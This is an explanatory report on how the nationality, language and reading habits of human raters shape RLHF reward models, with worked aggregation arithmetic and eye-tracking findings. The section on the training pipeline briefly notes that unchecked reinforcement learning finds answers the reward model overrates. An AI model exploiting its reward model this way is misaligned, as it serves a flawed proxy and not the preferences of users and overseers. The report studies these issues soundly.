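# Cultural and Linguistic Variation in the Human Signals Used for AI Alignment

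## How human judgments train AI systems, and who supplies them

Human signals are the things people do or say that developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. The most common kind is a choice, in which a paid worker reads two chatbot answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred one. This method is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, so it matters which people make the choices. Workers in Dhaka and Denver may disagree about how blunt a reply should be, or about when a family's wishes outweigh an individual's. Even workers who agree may give different ratings because they read English at different speeds or use a seven-point scale differently.

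Much of the concern about who supplies these judgments comes from psychology. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They argued that because most psychological experiments had drawn their subjects from such societies, the findings might not hold for the rest of humanity. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) made a similar criticism of AI in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, though they cautioned that the five adjectives do not exactly match the gaps in AI. Their evidence includes a 2018 demographic study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which found that 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% were in India.

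### From a choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. The resulting model is fluent but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. To address this, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). This produced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which surveys the published documentation for six families of models, describes RLHF and its close relatives as the de facto standard for this stage of development.

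Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which record which of two answers the contractor preferred. OpenAI discarded ties, so a ranking of four answers yielded at most six pairs and a ranking of nine at most 36.

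The pairs train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody supplies the correct number. The reward model has only the choices to go on, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons connects the two:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a user asks how to turn down a dinner invitation from a senior colleague. Answer A apologises at length, answer B declines in one sentence, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B therefore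 leads to a much larger adjustment, which moves the two scores closer together. Over many pairs, training fits the predicted probabilities to the observed choices as closely as the model allows. Only the gap between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Because the raters' choices determine these gaps, a score can only be interpreted in relation to the raters who supplied them.

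In the last stage, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this process finds answers that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for straying from the earlier model trained by imitation. The penalty was mild, at 0.02 times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer had become, so an answer that had become a hundred times likelier lost about 0.09 points. People label nothing at this stage, and the contractors' preferences affect training on these prompts only through the reward model's predictions. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reinforcement learning and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, but it depends just as much on who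 chose the preferred answers.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the version that Anthropic, developer of the chatbot Claude, built in the same period. For helpfulness, their reward model's percentages closely matched their own workers' choices. They inferred that people who use the finished model would prefer its answers at a predictable rate if the workers represent those people well. Much of the research on cultural variation is about whether workers do represent users well.

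### Judgments and behaviour

A choice between answers is an explicit judgment because the rater knows that someone wants their opinion. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists other forms, including yes-or-no verdicts and comments in ordinary prose. It also shows a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to pick between two replies. Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices are used to train later reward models, in which case the raters include customers as well as contractors.

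Behavioural signals come from what people do without being asked for a judgment, such as how long they spend on a paragraph, whether they reread it, and where their eyes stop. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) combines behavioural signals with explicit judgments, using cues such as visible emotion to work out which parts of a conversation earned its single overall rating. The researchers did not collect participants' demographics and instead gave the general figures for Mechanical Turk. Studies often lack this demographic information, which matters for behaviour as much as for opinion because reading habits also differ between languages.

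### Who the raters were

The best-known record of a commercial rater pool is a small table in the appendix of the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albanians, Brazilians, Canadians, Colombians, Indians, Uruguayans and Zimbabweans made up 5% each. Here 22% is four people and 5% is one. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree.

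Later writers have read more into this table than it supports. Lodoen and Orchard describe OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 50% of the workforce, but the survey's figure is 44% of respondents. Chalkidis places 53% of the labellers in Southeast Asia, but that figure comes from a question about ethnicity, not residence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an essay on making the method more pluralistic, also relies on the table, noting that OpenAI has disclosed little. An earlier OpenAI project had a similar mix of labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 labellers and described the group as more likely to be White and American, although 30% were Filipino.

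For Anthropic's early data, Bai and colleagues recruited mainly Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States. When the team began selecting regular workers, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data. In the demographic survey, 68% of the 28 selected workers and 82% of the 115 others were white. The team had tried the international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Fluent English probably mattered a lot in that judgment, since the researchers assessed workers mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were.

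Other 2022 studies also drew their participants from a single country. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Of these workers, 79% were white, and about 50 produced roughly 80% of the attacks. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), from the London laboratory DeepMind, used only participants who lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language; 81% were white.

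Open projects widened recruitment in different ways. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports 270 replies to a survey that the organisers advertised on the project's Discord server. The respondents were overwhelmingly male, with varied education and experience of AI, and the organisers note that advertising there favoured people who were active on the server at the time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited most widely for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset that the chip company Nvidia released in 2025, with annotators in more than 80 countries and tasks in 13 natural languages and 14 programming languages. However, most of the work could still have come from a few countries, because a count of countries does not give each one's share. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record where each rater comes from, although *The PRISM Alignment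 Dataset* (2024) acknowledges that its sample still skews White, Western and educated.

So only some of the rater pools used to train AI are Western. Nationality is a poor guide to what a rater's choices express, because companies select and instruct the people they hire. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about which passages were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cut-off at 75%. A contractor in Manila who passed had shown that they could predict what researchers in California would choose. OpenAI then gave labellers detailed written instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. For final evaluations, it asked them to be sensitive to other countries, for example by not assuming that "football" meant the American game. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive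 from a customer assistant, a standard from commercial service work. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers, themselves and OpenAI's customers. Those customers supplied the prompts, and the company had at first admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees.

Anthropic drew its workers from a narrow pool and gave them loose instructions. They could mostly interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, and they agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. American workers' own views of what is rude or dangerous could therefore influence Anthropic's data more than Bangladeshi workers' views could influence OpenAI's.

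Ouyang and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of raters may matter less than all this suggests. They hired a second set of labellers, who had not passed the screening and produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first had. In another test they split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data had been used in training. But the second set of labellers came through the same two vendors, and the five groups all came from one pool. The results show that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of individuals, but it remains unclear how well it would predict the choices of a population absent from the pool.

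Even this much detail is missing for current models. Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI about its labellers after InstructGPT. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several data-work platforms without describing the workers, and Google reports considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects. Journalists have reported some details. Wangari and Vaidyanathan, in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, report that outsourcing firms employ people for AI training and other digital work in 39 African countries. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of South African job advertisements for "AI tutors". Neither report establishes how much of the work consists of choosing between answers rather than other data tasks.

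### The dispute over "delve"

Vocabulary seemed to offer evidence of raters' influence. After ChatGPT's release, certain words, especially "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts. In April 2024, Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian*, proposed that "delve" is more common in varieties of English that raters speak, such as Nigerian English, and that the models learned to use it because raters approved of it.

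Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in the medical database PubMed between 2020 and 2024. They then searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of samples from different national varieties, and found none in which the 21 words were especially frequent. This is weaker evidence against the dialect explanation than it may appear, because most of the samples hold only about a million words. In PubMed in 2020, "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words. If it is similarly rare in general English, one country could use it several times as often as another and the difference would barely show in the samples.

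The same researchers, Juzek and Ward, found better support for a general effect of feedback. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which has gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, by measuring how well each predicted abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. Lower scores mean more predictable text. The base version's scores were almost equal for human text (1.62) and ChatGPT's text (1.63), while the chat version's were lower for ChatGPT's text (0.89 against 1.05). The comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of ChatGPT's style. Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, and found no significant preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because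 they already associated the word with AI.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a later, larger trial with 400 people from countries in the global South where English is official or widely used, 90% of them from Africa. Participants chose between paired abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had more of the words that a newer Llama model uses more often after training on feedback. "Delve" and other notorious examples were absent. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the remaining 4,039 choices, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words. This result is significant at the 1% level in a chi-square test, but that test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to twenty. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between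 items, gives the same 52.4%. Its reported z value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors above an even split.

Taken at face value, 52.4% corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a gap this tiny if it is always in the same direction. But the trial had no comparison group in Europe or North America, so it cannot show that African readers like these words more than other readers do. Juzek and Ward name age, dialect and hurried reading as rival explanations, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. The only African national in OpenAI's 2022 survey was Zimbabwean, although later annotator pools may have been quite different. Human feedback probably did contribute to the overuse, but the specifically African explanation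 is still a conjecture.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Ratings are no longer the only way to teach a model what counts as a good answer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and a model produces answers that follow them. Developers then train on the contrast between these answers and answers written without the principles. The broader name for this approach is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Chalkidis describes a related technique, deliberative alignment, which also uses model-written examples in place of human ones and is meant for models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

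Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that a constitution states values explicitly, while human feedback leaves them implicit. Its early constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which it uses in training. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one includes reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and an order of priority for conflicting aims.

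Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human rating this replaces. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 4 still describes workers who select the outputs they prefer, and Chalkidis found no figures for the amount of such data in any Claude model after the first. To the extent that principles do replace ratings, the people who write the principles, rather than the raters, determine whose norms a model follows. These writers are far fewer and usually work for the developer, and Chalkidis found that companies often leave unclear who chose their objectives. The model must also interpret the principles. When it has to pick the more respectful of two answers, it relies on what its earlier training, including human ratings, has taught it about respect.

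### Five ways two populations' signals can differ

When a developer collects signals in two countries and the results differ, the most obvious explanation is that the raters have different values. For example, two raters may understand both answers, but only one thinks a young adult should follow her parents' advice about marriage. More careful measurement will not remove this disagreement, and training one reward model on both groups' choices only hides it.

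People who hold the same opinion can also give different ratings, because some avoid the ends of a scale and others favor them. Asking people to choose between two answers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded every comparison at the weakest level. If one group of workers expressed its preferences more cautiously than another, this rule would discard a larger share of its data and give the other group more influence.

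Raters have to read and understand an answer before they can judge it. Those who work in a second language, or who are paid by the task and in a hurry, may judge it by its length, tone or impressive vocabulary. Some of OpenAI's labellers used a translation service to evaluate simple prompts in languages they did not speak, so their choices depended partly on the translation. When the signal is behavioural, a long pause over a sentence may reflect the script or the reader's fluency and have nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

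Populations also differ in what they ask. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, so the group that supplied the judgments also chose the topics. OpenAI's prompts came mostly from its customers, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. If people in one country ask about visa forms and people in another ask about car insurance, the judgments collected from them may differ even if they would agree on every answer. A reward model trained without any questions about arranging a funeral in Lagos has to extrapolate from the questions in its training data.

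Finally, raters can choose only from the candidate set, the answers a developer shows them. These answers reflect the tendencies of the models that produce them. InstructGPT, for example, often replied in English to instructions in other languages. If both answers to a question about a family quarrel recommend setting firm boundaries, a rater who would have advised patience and an uncle's help must still pick one, and the dataset records a preference for boundaries. For part of its project, Anthropic let its Upwork workers edit an answer and stored the edited version as the preferred one, which would allow such a rater to add the missing advice. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than a tenth of the data from that phase.

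## What a reward model learns when groups of raters disagree

Suppose two groups of raters read the same pair of answers, understand both, and have different preferences. Standard RLHF pools their choices and trains one reward model on all of them, without recording which group made each choice. For a single question with two answers, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out what the model learns.

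### One standard from two groups

Take the earlier example of turning down a senior colleague's dinner invitation, where answer A apologises at length and answer B declines in one sentence. Group E supplies 80% of the labels, and its raters choose A with probability 0.75. Group F supplies the other 20%, and its raters choose A with probability 0.20. A label picked at random from the pool favours A with probability

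0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.64

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that, with enough data, the pooled reward model's prediction approaches the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 64% probability of choosing A corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, in A's favour. That gap describes neither group, since E's choices imply a gap of 1.10 in favour of A and F's imply 1.39 in favour of B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the user whose tastes a pooled reward describes "mythical".

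A test on pooled data would not expose the problem, because the model's prediction of 64% matches the share of labels that favour A. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall rate of 50% exactly.

At this stage the score still reflects the 36% of labels that favoured B. Reinforcement learning then removes nearly all of their influence, despite its penalty for drifting from the starting model (the reference model). At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(reward/weight), where the weight is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the weight is 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely, the odds of A over B become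 (0.64/0.36)^10, or about 315 to 1. The trained model therefore gives A about 99.7% of the time to everyone, including members of F, who would choose B four times in five.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this rule in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and put the usual weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At a weight of 0.02, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, B would appear about once in three trillion answers. Real training may not reach the optimum, so these figures indicate the direction and strength of the training pressure, not how a released model behaves.

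Slocum and his co-authors propose to split the penalty in two, so that a developer can reward variety separately from closeness to the reference model. At one setting the model gives A 64% of the time and B 36%, in proportion to the labels. A member of F would still get A more often than B, because the model uses the same probabilities for everyone. The researchers also found that quality starts to fall as variety increases. One reason may be that some disagreement is error, as much of it probably is in Anthropic's early data. Where the minority's labels are mistakes, amplifying the majority's preference corrects them. But a developer can't tell from the pooled labels whether a dissenting choice was a mistake or a preference.

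### Reweighting and conditioning

Balanced recruitment, an obvious fix, can change whose preference prevails, but it cannot give each group its own answer, because the reward model has only one score for each answer. If E and F count equally, the pooled probability becomes 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.475, and the reward gap is 0.10 in B's favour. After the same training, the model gives everyone B about 73% of the time. E's members, who would choose A three times in four, now usually get the answer they like less. The reward model scores A higher only when E supplies more than about 54.5% of the labels.

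Weighting the groups equally also gives each label from F four times the influence of a label from E. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, treat an average over people as the natural default and think departures from it need strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Some evidence for equal weights comes from a different task. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models estimate national survey results from simulated demographic groups. Equal weights came slightly closer to the real surveys than population weights on all four models, partly because the estimates were worse for the larger groups. This supports giving poor estimates less weight, but has little bearing on how much influence each group should have.

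In conditioning, the developer adds the rater's group to the reward model's input, so the same answer can have one score for E and another for F. The model then learns both original gaps, 1.10 in favour of A for E and 1.39 in favour of B for F. If the language model also receives the group, the same training gives E's members A more than 99.99% of the time and gives F's members B just as reliably. Training still amplifies the majority preference within each group. A quarter of E's choices favoured B, and if those choices came from particular people who always want a short reply, those people are now in the position F was in before conditioning.

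The developer also has to know who belongs to which group, both during training and when someone uses the finished system. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculated how many labels are needed to train one language model that serves many groups, which may overlap. For a given accuracy, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. A guarantee for a group that makes up 20% of raters takes about five times as many labels in total as the same guarantee for the whole population, and for a 1% group it takes a hundred times as many.

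Whether conditioning on a rater's group is worth the expense depends on how much the group reveals about its members' preferences. The method does nearly as well as possible for a group whose members share a favourite answer, but a group label unrelated to preferences brings no improvement in the worst case. Brodkey's team tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have given 1.28 times the average satisfaction that a leading pooled method achieved. Conditioning reduced this ratio to 1.08.

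Developers can reduce the resources needed by letting groups share most of a model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a design in which all raters share a few scoring functions and each rater has only a short list of weights for combining them. It credits the idea to earlier work on low-rank reward models. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model trained on everyone's preferences to set how much each of a minority's preference pairs counts.

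### Hidden context and the Borda count

Most preference datasets do not record the rater's group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

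Context can be partly hidden from the reward model. If F's raters write their prompts in Bengali and E's write in English, the language of a prompt is a good clue to the rater's group. When both write in English, the prompt gives little indication of the group.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves, as its main theorem, that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the candidate set. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

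Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an answer with a higher Borda count must get a higher score from the reward model. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against its opponents. The result follows because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate.

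With two answers, the Borda count favours whichever gets more of the pooled labels. With three or more, the winner may be a compromise that few people love or dislike. Shirali's team found an example in a Pew Research Center survey that asked Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of four options first, although Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning each ranked it only second or third. Pooling therefore imposes one ranking on everyone, which may not put the majority's favourite first.

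The ranking also depends on which alternatives raters see and how often. In another of the team's examples, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and both find a third answer mediocre. Raising the mediocre answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. In 306 of 1,519 Pew questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking, and in 136 it could alter the top choice. The groups in this analysis were American political groups, and the researchers inferred the comparisons from survey answers, but a developer who draws candidates from an existing chatbot also determines which answers raters see and how often.

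Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice, which discards the minority's labels before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this also replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. If three raters drawn from the pool of E and F vote on the dinner invitation, A wins about 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a single rater.

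Sometimes no set of scores can fit the pooled choices. Suppose three equal groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Fitting each result requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69, but the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. Training therefore gives all three answers the same score, as if every rater were indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model able to draw finer distinctions between answers can expose more of these cycles, so a more detailed model does not always fit pooled preferences better.

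Real reward models face a further constraint because they must score every answer with the same parameters. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes how a model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can, even when trained perfectly, rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This can happen when fitting the other comparisons outweighs fitting the unanimous one.

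### Strength of preference

In the Pell Grant example, the minority cares far more than the majority, but a rater's choice between two answers shows little about how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Gölz's team measured how much average satisfaction can be lost as a result. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method delivers.

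The size of the loss depends on how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. Suppose a rater who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable average satisfaction. As raters become more reliable, RLHF's guarantee falls to half of the best possible guarantee or less. A penalty for drifting from the reference model can make the loss much larger if raters compared answers which that model rarely produces.

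An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote of the raters. But a good average for the whole population can still leave a minority with a poor result, and Nash learning would not help group F. A beats B by 64% to 36%, so without a penalty Nash learning would give everyone A every time.

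Linking the labels given by the same anonymous rater can reveal differences between groups, even when the raters' nationalities are unknown. Suppose each rater judges two questions that divide groups E and F in the same way. If all raters were alike and chose A with probability 0.64, about 41% of them would choose A both times. With the two groups, the figure is 46%. This difference cannot be detected from one label per rater. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in a population.

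### The max-min remedy

The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the last two steps. The developer must choose the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to each one.

Chakraborty's team motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. For reward models that add up weighted features, they derive a minimum for how far a model trained on pooled choices falls short of one trained for a particular group. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels shrinks. With two groups, the part of the formula that depends on the group is the distance between its probability and the pooled one, which is 0.44 for F (0.64 − 0.20) and 0.11 for E (0.75 − 0.64).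 One model therefore cannot be ideal for both groups, though it could still be a useful compromise.

Their remedy is to train the language model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the dinner example, if each group's less-liked answer scores 0, then A scores 1.10 for group E and B scores 1.39 for group F. The max-min solution is for the model to give A about 56% of the time, which makes the two groups equally satisfied.

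That figure depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding one point to both of F's scores changes none of F's predicted choices, because those depend only on the gap between the scores. But F now appears better off, and the solution changes to choosing A 96% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that averaging is essentially the only way to combine groups' rewards that avoids this problem, and their proof rules out max-min. To apply max-min, a developer needs some other basis for judging that one group is as satisfied as another, because this can't be determined from choices between answers.

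GPT-4 simulated the raters in the experiments. When two simulated groups were equally common, a pooled reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. Chakraborty's team then compared trained language models with the model they had started from. The max-min version won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, while the version from pooled training at ten to one won 55% and 45%. However, the max-min method seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group. Pooled training on equal numbers scored 56% and 52%, so part of the improvement may come from the balance of the data.

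### How much real groups disagree

The example depends on the probabilities 0.75 and 0.20, which are invented. If F's raters chose A with probability 0.60, the pooled figure would be 0.72, both groups would usually get the answer they preferred, and conditioning would change very little. Pooling overrules a group only when most of its members want something different from the pooled result. We can work out mathematically what happens then, but not how often it happens or how far apart the groups are.

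Most studies that demonstrate the problem build the disagreement into their data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, finds that averaging fails minority groups, but it uses controlled preference data and fixed groups and leaves datasets from real products to later work. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collected judgments from 20 participants in Malaysia. For 79% of its 107 prompts, a majority found more than one answer acceptable. The paper concludes that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. The finding also suggests that a group whose favourite loses may often still get an answer it can accept, which would make the harm smaller than forced choices imply. A sample of 20 people in one country cannot show how often countries differ.

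Even if 0.20 were a measured figure, it would not explain why F's raters reject the long apology. They might find it insincere, or tiring to read in a second language. A reward model conditioned on the group would learn the same preference for short replies in either case.

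## Eye-tracking experiments on reading in different languages

Eye tracking measures the effort of reading a text more directly than raters' choices do. The trackers' cameras record where a person is looking, often a thousand times a second, and psychologists have used them to compare readers of many languages. The results matter to developers who hope to learn from behavioural signals, such as the time a user spends on a paragraph, because the same behaviour may mean different things in different populations.

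### What an eye tracker records

When people read, their eyes stop on one spot for about a quarter of a second, then jump to another. The stops are called fixations and the jumps saccades, and readers take in very little during a saccade. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), who survey the available datasets in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, describe how software groups the raw screen coordinates into fixations and saccades and then calculates figures for each word. These figures depend on the settings, so a laboratory that counts pauses of at least 50 milliseconds as fixations will get different figures from one that requires 150, even from the same recording.

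Suppose someone reads "The committee postponed the vote". Her eyes stop on "committee" for 220 milliseconds, on "postponed" for 250 and on "vote" for 200, then return to "postponed" for another 180. The movement back is called a regression. Her gaze duration on "postponed", which covers only the first visit, is 250 milliseconds, and her total reading time for the word is 430. Her eyes skip "The" and "the", so her skipping rate is two words in five, or 40%. She probably still reads both, because people can often identify a short word without looking straight at it.

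### The Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus

Most of what psychologists know about these measures comes from studies of English. In *Expanding horizons of cross-linguistic research on reading*, Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) counted the languages studied in 1,078 eye-tracking papers from 2000 to 2018. English was studied in 57.5% of them, Chinese in 11% and German in 9.7%. Only 40 papers compared languages directly, and none compared more than three. Researchers who rely on this literature could easily assume that a finding specific to English applies to reading in general.

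The same researchers therefore organised the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO), a collection of recordings that laboratories around the world make in the same way. For the first wave, laboratories in 13 countries recorded 580 university students as they each read 12 short encyclopedic texts in their first language. The topics included beekeeping and national flags. The teams translated five texts closely from English, and in most cases a second translator translated them back as a check. For the other seven, each laboratory prepared its own text, nearly always on the same topic as the English one and of similar length and difficulty. All the laboratories used the same make of eye tracker and a chin rest, and asked four yes-or-no questions after each text.

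The two kinds of text let the researchers test whether readers of different languages behaved differently only because their texts had different content. The results were similar for both, so content probably doesn't explain the differences, at least for encyclopedic prose.

Even a close translation can have a very different number of words from the original. The text on wine tasting has 199 words in English, 229 in Spanish and 135 in Finnish. If three people each read one of these versions in a minute, their reading speeds are 199, 229 and 135 words per minute, though they took in the same information in the same time. A developer who compared users by words per minute would wrongly conclude that the Finnish reader was slower.

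Siegelman's team averaged each measure for each person and tested how well the person's language predicted that average. Language explained 46% of the variance in skipping rate, meaning that guessing each reader's rate from the average for their language gives squared errors about 46% smaller than guessing the overall average for everyone. Language explained much less of the variance in fixation times: 5% for the first fixation on a word, 13% for total reading time and 16% for gaze duration.

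### Skipping and word length

Word length appears to account for about three quarters of the variation in skipping between the 13 languages. This estimate is the square of the correlation (−0.88) between a language's average word length and the estimated skipping rate for a word of that length. Korean words averaged 2.9 characters, and readers skipped a word of that length an estimated 29% of the time. For Finnish, the figures were 7.8 characters and 6%. A Korean character usually represents two or three sounds in one block, while Finnish adds grammatical endings to words and writes long compounds without spaces.

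Within each language, readers also skipped longer words less often, and each extra character reduced skipping by about the same amount whether the language's words were long or short. This suggests that a person equally fluent in Korean and Finnish would skip far more words in Korean. A developer who treated skipping more than 15% of words as a sign of inattention would judge the typical Korean reader inattentive and the typical Finnish reader attentive, mostly because of how the two languages write words.

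A correction based on related languages would not solve the problem. When Siegelman and colleagues grouped the languages by their readers' eye movements, English and Dutch fell into one cluster and German and Norwegian into another, although all four are Germanic. The clearest group was Finnish, Estonian and Turkish, the languages with the longest words. A language's average also does not describe each of its readers. More than 40% of the Finns and Estonians did not show the combination of low skipping and few repeat fixations that was most typical of their samples.

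*Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* (Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) describes the addition of 654 readers at 16 sites, which raised the total to 21 written languages. The new languages included Hindi, Basque and Mandarin Chinese. Readers of Chinese skipped more words and made more regressions than readers of the other languages, probably because Chinese words have so few characters. Hindi and Basque readers made more and longer fixations than most. The skipping rate for Chinese also depends on where linguists marked the word boundaries, because the script has no spaces between words.

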